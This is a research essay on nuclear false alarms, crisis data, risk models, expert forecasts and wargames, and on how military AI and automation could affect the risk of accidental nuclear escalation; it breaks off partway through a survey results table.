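NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and a faulty 46-cent chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so its officers could not see what the other command posts were seeing.

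Three days later it happened again, and SAC's crews restarted their engines. Brown told Carter that engineers had installed software to catch the error but that it had failed. Hart and Goldwater add that NORAD was running the same equipment to reproduce the fault. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then ordered commanders not to move forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless sensors directly confirmed them, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive.

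The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary. He wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates it to June 1980. June fits better because the November alarm happened during the working day. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so other details could be wrong too.

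### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was different because the sensor was wrong. The new warning system, Oko, reported one launch and eventually five. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think that high clouds above a missile field in Montana reflected sunlight into a Soviet satellite. The Soviet designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce such reflections, but that night the sun, clouds and satellite lined up in a way that produced them.

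Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that checked these warnings. Tensions were high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov reported the warnings as a false alarm less than five minutes after they began. He reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Russia Matters reports that he also said ground radars had shown no attack, though the radars could not have detected missiles still below the horizon.

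*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Peace Magazine, 2000) says the alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, contrary to the popular story that Petrov saved the world by keeping it from his superiors. Several levels of command stood between him and any order to fire. Soviet forces also planned mainly to retaliate after nuclear warheads had exploded on Soviet territory, so a satellite warning would probably not have been enough for a launch. Given those procedures, Chatham House's claim that the alarm could very easily have led to nuclear war seems too strong. But if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, Soviet forces might have raised their readiness, and the United States might have noticed.

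Petrov's reasoning also depended on how few missiles the false alarm showed. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the reflections had looked like hundreds of missiles. The American simulation of 1979 showed a massive attack, and officers rejected it only because they could check other sensors.

### RYaN and Able Archer 83

By then the Soviet Union was also using a computer to judge whether an attack was coming. In 1981 the KGB began RYaN, a programme named after the Russian abbreviation for nuclear missile attack. The KGB told officers abroad to watch for signs of Western preparations, such as ministries lit late at night or unusual blood-donation drives. A computer model combined about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors to express Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. According to a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence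 Advisory Board, KGB analysts considered 60% safe and 40% dangerously weak. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45%.

The computer's score depended on what its designers thought made a surprise attack likely, although it looked like a measurement. The reports that reached Moscow were no more reliable. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, said that his colleagues did not believe the alarming details they reported, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took those details as confirmation. It is unclear how much Soviet leaders relied on the score.

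In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders practised ordering the use of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert and prepared nuclear weapons for their aircraft. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that an American intelligence advisory board thought the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive quotes an American intelligence agency that called the episode the most dangerous Soviet-American confrontation since 1962. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer, advised against raising the American alert level in response, which may have kept the two sides from reacting to each other.

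Others think the scare is exaggerated. The historian Simon Miles used Eastern bloc archives to argue in 2020 that Soviet and allied intelligence services knew Able Archer was an exercise and that Moscow did not expect an attack. Militaries often increase readiness when a rival holds exercises nearby, so the American documents are good evidence of an unusual Soviet alert but weak evidence that Soviet leaders were close to ordering a strike. If they were, their fear came mainly from politics, and RYaN amplified it by expressing it as a number.

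### How automatic was Perimeter?

Soviet leaders also feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation, so in the early 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, which the National Security Archive describes as semi-automatic. If the system lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to missiles in their silos.

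The journalist David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of the system, but that the leadership chose to keep people in the bunker. Many popular accounts, which call the system "Dead Hand", nevertheless describe a computer that could retaliate by itself. Even with people in the bunker, Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, was uneasy that so few people would make the decision with so much automation. Those officers would have had no contact with anyone who could correct a mistake, and by the time they had to act, the machine's conditions would already have pointed only to retaliation.

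Perimeter could also have made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who is sure that someone will retaliate after his death has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so Perimeter could not deter an American attack the way Schelling's automatic threats would. Only Russian records could show how much freedom the officers had to decide.

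### A research rocket and a stray missile

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. The rocket's path looked to them like that of an American submarine missile that might explode high above Russia and blind its radars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the operators alerted a duty general, who decided to inform the highest levels. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

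A former CIA official called this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) questions that judgement because several sources say Moscow quickly realised its mistake. Forden points out that Russian satellites were still watching the American missile fields and would have shown that no larger attack was following. The Russian military insisted that its system had stopped the alarm at the right time, but ten years later PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* noted that Russia had never officially disclosed the details.

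On 9 March 2022, an Indian crew accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile during maintenance, and it landed about 120 km inside Pakistan. The missile carried no live warhead and hurt nobody. Pakistan tracked it but did not retaliate. India admitted the accident two days later and at first called it a technical malfunction. It later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure.

India and Pakistan were not in a crisis when India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan in March 2022, so Pakistan had little reason to read a single missile as the start of a war. If a stray BrahMos had landed near Pakistan's nuclear command centres during the fighting of May 2025, Pakistan would have had good reason to think India had aimed it there.

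### When the people at the screen could fire

Conventional air defence shows what can happen when the people who receive an alarm also control the weapons. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off nearby. The crew mistook it for a fighter diving towards them, fired seven minutes after take-off and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal. The crew should have trusted it, unlike the faulty system that Petrov rightly distrusted. The Navy's inquiry concluded that stressed sailors had unconsciously made the data fit the attack they expected.

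During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American Navy jet that had also been misidentified as a missile, killing its pilot.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. It also found about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Even an accurate system can make many mistakes under those conditions. If there are 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles, a system that wrongly classifies one flight in 10,000 will identify about four friendly flights as missiles, along with the nine real ones.

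Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. Iran was expecting retaliation. According to Iran's aviation authority, soldiers had moved an air-defence launcher without realigning it to north, so the airliner appeared to be coming from the wrong direction. The operator could not reach his commanders and fired without permission, killing 176 people. A Canadian government inquiry complained that Iran had not provided evidence for important parts of this account.

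### Inevitable accidents or working safeguards

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that American officials were too confident in their safeguards. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small faults in a system with many interacting parts can combine in ways nobody planned for. If each step quickly triggers the next, people may have no time to intervene. Adding safeguards does not always help, because each one is another part that can fail. For example, the false alarms of June 1980 came from messages that NORAD sent to check that its lines were working.

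Sagan also argued that organisations learn poorly from such failures because blaming a chip or a technician is easier than redesigning the system. NORAD's record partly supports this. The chip failed only seven months after the simulated attack, and the first repair did not prevent another failure three days later. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials were complacent about them.

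Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had recognized that the data were wrong and stopped the reaction. Starting the bombers' engines only prepared them to escape an attack, and sending them on a mission would have required many more decisions. NORAD had also learned from the false alarm in November 1979, since it launched no fighters in June. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, was more critical and said that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis.

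The frequency of the alarms supports Sagan, but officers stopped all of them, which supports his opponents. In the American cases of 1979 and 1980 that came from faulty computers, however, the satellites and radars kept working, so these cases provide little evidence of how officers would cope if the sensors were wrong as well. In a memo from the time, published by the National Security Archive, Odom argued against launching missiles on electronic warning because the systems were "just not good enough". Blair thought that adopting this launch option in the late 1970s had weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was real.

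Analysts have used these alarms in fault-tree estimates of the risk of accidental war. Those estimates depend on how often people would fail to catch an error, and the historical record contains no such failure at the nuclear level. RAND finds that the United States does not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

### Are alarms dangerous mainly in crises?

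In the formal models, a false alarm is much more dangerous during a crisis. To test this properly, we would need to compare similar alarms in calm and tense periods. One alarm occurred during the Cuban missile crisis, on 28 October 1962, when an American radar station reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Operators had been running a test tape when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. There was too little time to respond before the predicted impact, and officers realised that the report was false when nothing exploded.

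| Episode | Political climate | Could those at the screen fire? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US radar, October 1962 | Severe crisis | No | No response |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Uneasy | No | Fighters and command aircraft took off |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Tense after the invasion of Afghanistan | No | Bombers started engines |
| Oko, September 1983 | Very tense | No | Petrov rejected the warning |
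| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Good | No | Alarm reached Yeltsin |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Fighting nearby | Yes | 290 deaths |
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | War | Yes | Three deaths |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Hours after a missile strike | Yes, without permission | 176 deaths |

The nuclear cases give the claim little support. Officers rejected alarms during severe tension in 1962 and 1983, and the alarm that went furthest up the chain of command came in 1995, when relations were good. The conventional cases support it better, and the Vincennes is the strongest example because its crew misread correct data while under threat.

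In every conventional case, however, the people watching the screen could also fire, so the table can't show whether the fighting or control of the weapons mattered more. The two are also connected, because a government that fears attack may delegate authority over nuclear weapons, as Pakistan reportedly plans to do. Its officers would then be in a position more like that of the Patriot crews. The officers aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 were close to that position in 1962.

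### What carries over to machine learning

The faults of 1979 and 1980 were between the sensors and the screens, so officers could check the sensor data and see that it showed no missiles. Machine learning does not have to remove that check, but a military could remove it by replacing officers' separate satellite and radar displays with one computer-generated assessment.

Officers were also lucky that the numbers in June 1980 made no sense. A machine-learning system may make more convincing mistakes. If engineers train it on simulated attacks, its false alarms could look like those simulations, much as the NORAD display did in November 1979.

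Petrov's false alarm is the one that most resembles a machine-learning failure. Oko failed in conditions its designers had not prepared for, and a neural network can fail in the same way when its input is unlike its training data. To fix Oko, Soviet programmers could rewrite the part of its program that filtered out reflections, but engineers who retrained a neural network to ignore sunlit clouds would have to check that it had not become worse at recognising missiles.

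Machine learning could reduce the number of routine alarms, because militaries have thousands of recorded examples of harmless events to train it on. This would help with a problem Brown worried about in 1980, that repeated false alarms might cause officers to ignore a real one. But false alarms also gave American officers in 1979 and 1980 a lot of practice in rejecting bad warnings. Officers whose system almost never raised a false alarm would have less practice and more reason to believe the next one, as the Patriot crews did.

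New software would not fix RYaN's problem. RYaN's designers chose its weights, and machine learning would derive them from data instead, but if intelligence officers report what their superiors want to hear, even a better algorithm will learn from the same bad reports.

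## Crisis statistics, probability models and expert forecasts

Political scientists have compiled datasets of crises, risk analysts have built models from records of false alarms, and forecasters have estimated the chance of nuclear war directly. Most of these figures don't measure how much AI, political crises and conventional military imbalance each contribute to nuclear escalation, although figures of this kind could in principle do so.

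### Who wins a nuclear crisis

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, asked which side gets its way when two nuclear-armed states confront each other. Scholars had disagreed over whether this depends on nuclear superiority (which side has the larger arsenal) or the balance of resolve (which side will run the greater risk of nuclear war). Kroenig combines the two, arguing that a larger arsenal makes a state more willing to take that risk. He coded 52 cases of one state facing another in a crisis and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. This held after he controlled for conventional military strength and for how states select themselves into crises. According to *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later book chapter based on the same cases, states with larger arsenals are over ten times more likely than those with smaller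 ones to achieve their basic goals.

*Survivability Not Superiority*, a reanalysis of Kroenig's data, points out that each pair of states appears twice, once from each side. A crisis that the United States won with more warheads is also recorded as one that the Soviet Union lost with fewer, so the 52 cases contain only 26 pairings. Counting each pairing twice makes the standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, too small by a factor of about 1.4. After correction, a result that seemed to be 2.4 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would accept, would be about 1.7 from zero, which many would not.

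The reanalysis also found that the superior and inferior states usually differed in other ways, so the estimated effect of superiority depends heavily on the choice of statistical model. It found a more consistent link between winning and having an assured second-strike capability. If that is right, technology that exposes a state's hidden forces could weaken its position in a crisis even if it keeps the same number of warheads.

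Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* defines compellent threats as demands that the target change the status quo, such as by leaving a disputed province. A warning not to invade the province would instead be a deterrent threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to get what they demanded. They argue that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing territory and that using them as punishment would harm the user too much to be worthwhile, though the weapons may still deter attacks. *Standoffs*, a chapter on the same subject, adds that states have rarely made an explicit nuclear threat alongside a compellent one.

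These findings conflict less than they seem to. All of Kroenig's cases involve two nuclear-armed states, while Sechser and Fuhrmann include many threats by or against states without nuclear weapons, and about a third of the period they study predates nuclear weapons.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that both sides of this debate neglect the states that back down early. Suppose a strong nuclear power makes demands on ten weaker states. Six concede before a crisis begins. The other four resist because they care more about the issue or have safer forces, and two of them win. A dataset of crises would contain only those four and suggest that nuclear superiority gave no advantage, although it had settled six of the ten disputes. The states that remain as a crisis escalates tend to be evenly matched, so the data may understate the effect of military strength of any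 kind, including conventional.

### Measuring the conventional balance

Kroenig controlled for conventional strength, holding it constant to isolate the effect of nuclear superiority. His result shows that conventional strength does not account for the advantage of a larger arsenal, but not how it affects the chance of nuclear use.

The conventional imbalance that might push a leader towards nuclear weapons is also hard to measure, because it is local and depends on how the fighting is going. Political scientists often use an index that combines each country's population, industry, energy consumption, military spending and number of soldiers. These are national totals, so they would not show that Soviet troops in Cuba in 1962 had no hope of resisting an American invasion.

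In a 2015 draft, Kroenig and Trager came closer to measuring a link between nuclear and conventional conflict by testing the stability-instability paradox. Using a new dataset of nuclear capabilities, they found that several measures of nuclear stability were associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict, as the paradox predicts.

*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) suggests that statistical studies disagree partly because they combine different kinds of crisis. It sorts crises by two variables. The first is whether either side has, and sees, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, because its forces are vulnerable or because it relies on the threat of first use. The second is whether leaders can control escalation, which depends on firm command arrangements, clear red lines, good communication and distance between the fighting and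 the nuclear forces. The table shows the four resulting types.

| Type of crisis | Incentive for first use | Controllable | Risk of nuclear use | What decides the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | Yes | Lowest | Conventional balance | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | Yes | Moderate, from deliberate use | Conventional balance, then nuclear balance at high levels | Kargil, 1999 |
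| Brinkmanship | Weak | No | Moderate, from loss of control | Resolve | Cuba, 1962 |
| Firestorm | Strong | No | Highest | Nuclear balance | A possible US–North Korean crisis |

In this scheme, conventional imbalance affects the incentive for first use, as in Pakistan's strategy. Military AI could affect both variables by improving the tracking of launchers and speeding up attacks on shared command systems. A technology that changed both could turn the safest kind of crisis into the most dangerous. Bell and Macdonald mention technology only as a possible addition for later research.

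Bell and Macdonald's analysis of Kargil shows how much judgement this kind of coding requires. They find that Pakistan had a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and evidence that Indian leaders knew it. When the army chief said India might have to open a second front, Prime Minister Vajpayee replied, "but General Sahib, they have a nuclear bomb!" Bell and Macdonald also cite reports that India assembled warheads and moved them near their delivery vehicles, although India denied moving nuclear weapons.

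They code the 1999 Kargil War as controllable, even though Pakistan delegated authority over its nuclear weapons. One of their reasons is that Pakistan's red lines were fairly clear, but part of their evidence is a list of conditions for nuclear use that General Kidwai gave in 2002, three years after the war. If Indian leaders were less certain of the red lines in 1999 than this list suggests, the war was less controllable and closer to a "firestorm" crisis than a "staircase" one.

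Bell and Macdonald also dispute Kroenig's view that India's nuclear superiority helped it win. Both countries had tested weapons only a year earlier, and neither could have known the other's arsenal well. Bell and Macdonald think India won because its conventional forces were pushing Pakistan back. With only 26 pairings in Kroenig's data, a few disputed cases like this could change the statistical result.

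### Why crisis data cannot rank the three factors

Kroenig measured who won crises, Sechser and Fuhrmann measured whether targets complied with demands, and Kroenig and Trager measured conventional conflict. None of them could measure what causes nuclear use in a crisis, because every crisis in their data ended without it.

Sorting the crises by conventional balance would not show how much an imbalance adds to the risk of nuclear use. Suppose that 13 of Kroenig's 26 pairings involved a severe conventional imbalance and 13 did not. Because neither group would include any nuclear use, the risk in each could be anything up to about 21% per case, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The record would therefore be compatible with a risk of 1% without an imbalance and 20% with one, or with the same risk in both groups.

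Additional crises would add evidence only slowly. If a conventional imbalance doubled the risk of nuclear use in a crisis from 1% to 2%, researchers would need more than 2,000 crises with an imbalance and more than 2,000 without one to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Around 70 of those crises would have ended in nuclear use.

The effect of military AI is even harder to measure, because almost none of these crises involved machine learning. Coding the May 2025 fighting as an AI case would not isolate that effect, because the crisis also involved new drones, longer-range strikes and two governments with decades of experience dealing with each other.

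### A model of launches on false alarms

Risk analysts can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened by breaking it into steps that have occurred before. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler used this method to estimate the probability of an American or Russian launch in response to a false alarm in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013). They call such a launch inadvertent war, although most strategists would class it as accidental escalation.

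The model is a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works back through the conditions that could produce it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of conditions that must all hold and adds the rates of alternative routes. For an ordinary false alarm to cause a launch in calm times, two kinds of sensor must appear to confirm an attack, officers must pass the warning up to a missile attack conference, and the leader must decide to fire. In a crisis, a single sensor report might reach the leader if officers cannot explain it in time.

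Barrett and colleagues base this difference partly on Bruce Blair's account of NORAD. Blair wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence warning. In a severe crisis, the intelligence might already suggest an attack, so a false signal from one faulty sensor could be enough for such a warning. NORAD also worried that an unexplained sensor failure might be sabotage, and in a nuclear crisis it would have treated such a failure as a sign of attack.

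The model's most important inputs come from a short, old record. Barrett and colleagues estimate the yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis at between zero and 6%, and most likely 2%, based on counting the Cuban missile crisis as the only one in 50 years. They assume that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. Their alarm rates come from American data for 1977 to 1983, when there were 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. NORAD stopped releasing such figures in the mid-1980s. For lack of better data, they assume that Russia's warning system is equivalent to America's.

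They ran the model 10,000 times with different combinations of inputs, once allowing mistaken launches at any time and once allowing them only in crises.

| When leaders might launch on a false alarm | Mean yearly probability | Median | Range covering 90% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| In calm or crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only in crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

Ruling out launches in calm periods cuts the mean risk by about half and the median by two-thirds. Crises account for the other half of the mean even though, with average inputs, they take up only about 0.16% of the time. In this model, a crisis day is therefore roughly 600 times as dangerous as a calm day.

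These estimates are probably too high. The mean risk from crises is about 1% a year, and the average chance of a crisis is 2.7% a year, so about a third of crises in the model would end in a mistaken launch. Much of this comes from how Barrett and colleagues handled events that have never happened. They first treated every probability from zero to 100% as equally likely, then adjusted for the cases on record. They knew of only one false alarm that had led an American or Russian leader to consider launching immediately, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. With one alarm and no launch, their method gives an average launch probability of one in three.

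Barrett and colleagues say that the ranges and overall trends deserve more weight than any particular value. They also warn that the total could be too low because the model omits many possible failures. As a rough check, they note that 37 years without such a war would be surprising if the yearly probability were above 8%, but this only counts against very high estimates.

The model is more useful for comparing policies, because the same doubtful inputs affect each option. Barrett and colleagues found that decision time was among the most important inputs. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Keeping both countries' forces off alert half the time would lower it to 0.5%. AI that gave leaders more time to check a warning might therefore reduce the risk substantially.

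When Barrett and colleagues lowered the false alarm rate in their model, the risk fell by a smaller proportion, because a shorter record of harmless alarms is weaker evidence that officers will stop the next one. This effect comes from the model's statistics and isn't evidence of how officers behave.

### How AI could change the risk from alarms

A much simpler version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how crises and AI interact. Suppose a serious false alarm happens once in ten years on average, and that two states are in crisis 5% of the time. The chance that an alarm causes a launch is 0.02 in a crisis and 0.0001 in calm. It is higher in a crisis, as in the formal models. The yearly risk is

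0.1 × (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.00011

or about one in 9,000. About nine-tenths of this comes from crises.

AI could raise or lower the risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists automation bias as a hazard of AI and better early warning as a benefit, but does not estimate the size of either. In the table, automation bias doubles the launch probability in a crisis, and better AI halves the number of alarms.

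| Change | Yearly risk | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.00011 | 1 |
| Three times as much time in crisis | 0.00031 | 2.8 |
| Launch probability in crisis doubles | 0.00021 | 1.9 |
| Half as many alarms | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| Half as many alarms, but launch probability in crisis doubles | 0.00010 | 0.96 |
| Three times as much time in crisis, and launch probability in crisis doubles | 0.00061 | 5.6 |

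An AI system that had both effects would leave the risk almost unchanged.

In the last row, AI's share of the increase depends on the order in which the changes are counted. The risk rises by 0.00050 when there are more crises and leaders also trust warnings more (automation bias). If the crises are counted first, they add 0.00020 and automation bias adds 0.00030, so AI seems responsible for 60% of the increase. If automation bias is counted first, it adds 0.00010 and the crises add 0.00040, so AI seems responsible for only 20%. An analyst could average the two orders and report 40%, but that would be an accounting convention.

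The effect of AI also depends on how common crises are. If the two states were in crisis only 0.16% of the time, as in Barrett and colleagues' model, doubling the launch probability in crises would raise the total risk by about a quarter instead of nearly doubling it.

Some of these numbers can be measured. The Federation of American Scientists proposes testing AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, but these tests could not show whether a president would act on a false warning.

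Neither this calculation nor Barrett and colleagues' model includes a state that deliberately uses nuclear weapons because it is losing a war. That omission could matter more than anything in the table. If a nuclear-armed state came close to a major conventional defeat once a century, and had a 5% chance of using nuclear weapons when it did, the yearly risk from that cause would be 0.0005, more than four times the starting risk from false alarms. A perfect warning system would not reduce that risk.

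### A model of every route to nuclear war

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to include every important route, and ended up with 14 scenarios. In six of them, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack but uses nuclear weapons anyway. These start from a crisis, a direct conventional war or a proxy war, and each can escalate intentionally or inadvertently. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun, perhaps because of a technical fault, a military exercise or an accidental explosion. The yearly rate of nuclear war is

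*N* = *T* × *P*(T) + *F* × *P*(F)

where *T* is the yearly rate of threats that could provoke deliberate first use, *F* is the rate of false beliefs about an attack, and each *P* is the chance that such an event leads to nuclear use.

Baum and colleagues point out that high tension can raise all four terms. Doubling each of them would quadruple the total risk. Political crisis therefore has an unusually large role, since it makes both dangerous events and dangerous responses more likely. Conventional defeat would mainly raise *P*(T). AI has no branch of its own, but an error in a warning system would raise *F*, automation bias would raise *P*(F), and better tracking of enemy forces could raise *P*(T).

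Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, but did not use them to calculate a probability. That would have required deciding how close each incident came to nuclear war, and experts disagree about that. Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War had come close, whereas other researchers count many near misses. Baum and colleagues thought any estimate at that stage would require a lot of guesswork.

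Baum and colleagues describe a 2008 model by Martin Hellman, an American engineer, of how a crisis like Cuba could lead to nuclear war. In the model, an event that could start such a crisis happens 0.06 times a year and becomes a crisis a third of the time. Hellman guessed that a crisis has a 10% to 50% chance of leading to nuclear use, and that nuclear use has a 10% to 50% chance of growing into full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly risk of full-scale war of 0.02% to 0.5%. This 25-fold range comes entirely from the last two steps, which have no historical record.

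### What expert forecasts add

Forecasters can consider factors that models leave out, including AI and the state of current wars, but their answers depend heavily on the question. In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar asked national security specialists for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years (none occurred). Their answers ranged from zero to 100%. The most common was about 5%, but only around a quarter of respondents chose it. Most respondents (79%) thought terrorists would be the most likely attackers. Barrett and colleagues, who used this survey in their model, suspect that its design led people to give higher probabilities than they believed.

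The Forecasting Research Institute published a more careful study in 2024, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* It asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, or roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year. At Barrett and colleagues' median rate, the chance of a mistaken US or Russian launch over the same period would be about 17%. Even the experts therefore thought the danger from all causes was much lower than that model's estimate for false alarms alone.

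A survey by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, seems far more pessimistic. Early in 2025, it reported that nearly half of 357 strategists and foresight specialists expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. But that would include the use of a single weapon that kills few people, and the share of respondents who expect an event is not its probability. If every respondent thinks an event has a 51% chance, all of them might say they expect it.

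*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which participants estimated the chance that, before 2100, nuclear weapons or AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Superforecasters gave medians of 4% for nuclear weapons and about 2% for AI. Nuclear specialists gave 8% for nuclear weapons, and AI specialists gave 12% for AI. The groups disagreed about which was more dangerous, perhaps because people who worry about a technology are more likely to specialise in it. The comparison is little help in estimating AI's role in nuclear escalation, because the AI figure includes disasters that don't involve nuclear weapons, and a war that began with a faulty AI warning would belong in both categories.

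Of these forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about policy come closest to measuring leverage. Its participants thought a package of six measures, including a secure crisis communications network, would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by about half. Similar questions could compare all three factors. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of nuclear use by 2035 at 3%, but at 2.7% if every nuclear-armed state kept machine learning out of its warning systems, at 2% if none of them came close to conventional defeat, and at 1.5% if serious crises became half as common.

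Experts disagree about the total risk by far more than any one of these changes would move it, so researchers would have to compare each forecaster's answers with their own starting estimate. The answers would still be opinions, but researchers could see whether people who disagree about how likely nuclear war is agree about what would make it less likely.

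## Wargames and experiments with people

Forecasters can only estimate how much each factor matters, but researchers can test its effect on people's decisions in an invented crisis.

In a survey experiment, people read a story and answer questions about it. The researcher randomly gives them slightly different versions, so if one group is more willing to fight, the change in the story is probably the reason. In a wargame, players usually work in teams and make a series of decisions as a crisis develops. Organisers run many wargames only once, for training or to explore a problem. War on the Rocks uses the term "analytic wargames" for those with controlled variables and enough repetitions to test a hypothesis.

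### Machines in place of crews

For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play crisis wargames in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The players who lost a drone responded with more restraint, and a survey experiment supported the result.

This partly fits a real case from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone and President Trump approved strikes in response but called them off. He said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. He also said he had learned that the strikes might kill 150 people, so the lack of a crew was not his only reason.

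More restraint after each loss does not necessarily make drones safer overall, because governments may send them where they would not risk a pilot. If drones halved the chance that a shootdown led to escalation but tripled the number of shootdowns, escalation would become 50% more common. The finding also applies to AI only where AI lets militaries remove more crews, since a person can fly a drone remotely without it.

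Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, used a wargame to explore a crisis between forces with AI and autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. But a single game has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same players would have escalated with crewed forces too. Wong and colleagues recommended wargaming more scenarios at both the operational and strategic levels.

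In crisis simulations for *Algorithmic Stability* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, players faced a rival nuclear state with different levels of AI. CSIS expects algorithms to spread through armed forces, intelligence agencies and foreign ministries. It also expects states to keep combining military threats with diplomacy, economic coercion and influence campaigns. This suggests that crises will remain political, but it doesn't establish how much AI changes the chance of nuclear use.

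### Threats that a machine would carry out

Schelling's argument about automatic threats depends on what the target believes. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this argument with a hypothetical scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin says that if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there, Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries.

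In one version of the story, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version the launch system was on.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and one of members of Parliament. For the second public sample, they removed the statements that a computer or Putin would make the final decision, since a real automated system might have an override. They expected this change to make any effect harder to find. The MPs saw the milder wording too, but each read both the automated and the non-automated version, in random order.

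Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, a measure of their belief in the threat. They also said whether Britain should join NATO in crossing it, a measure of their willingness to back down. The table shows how the automated threat changed their answers compared with the threat Putin controlled.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
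|---|---|---|---|
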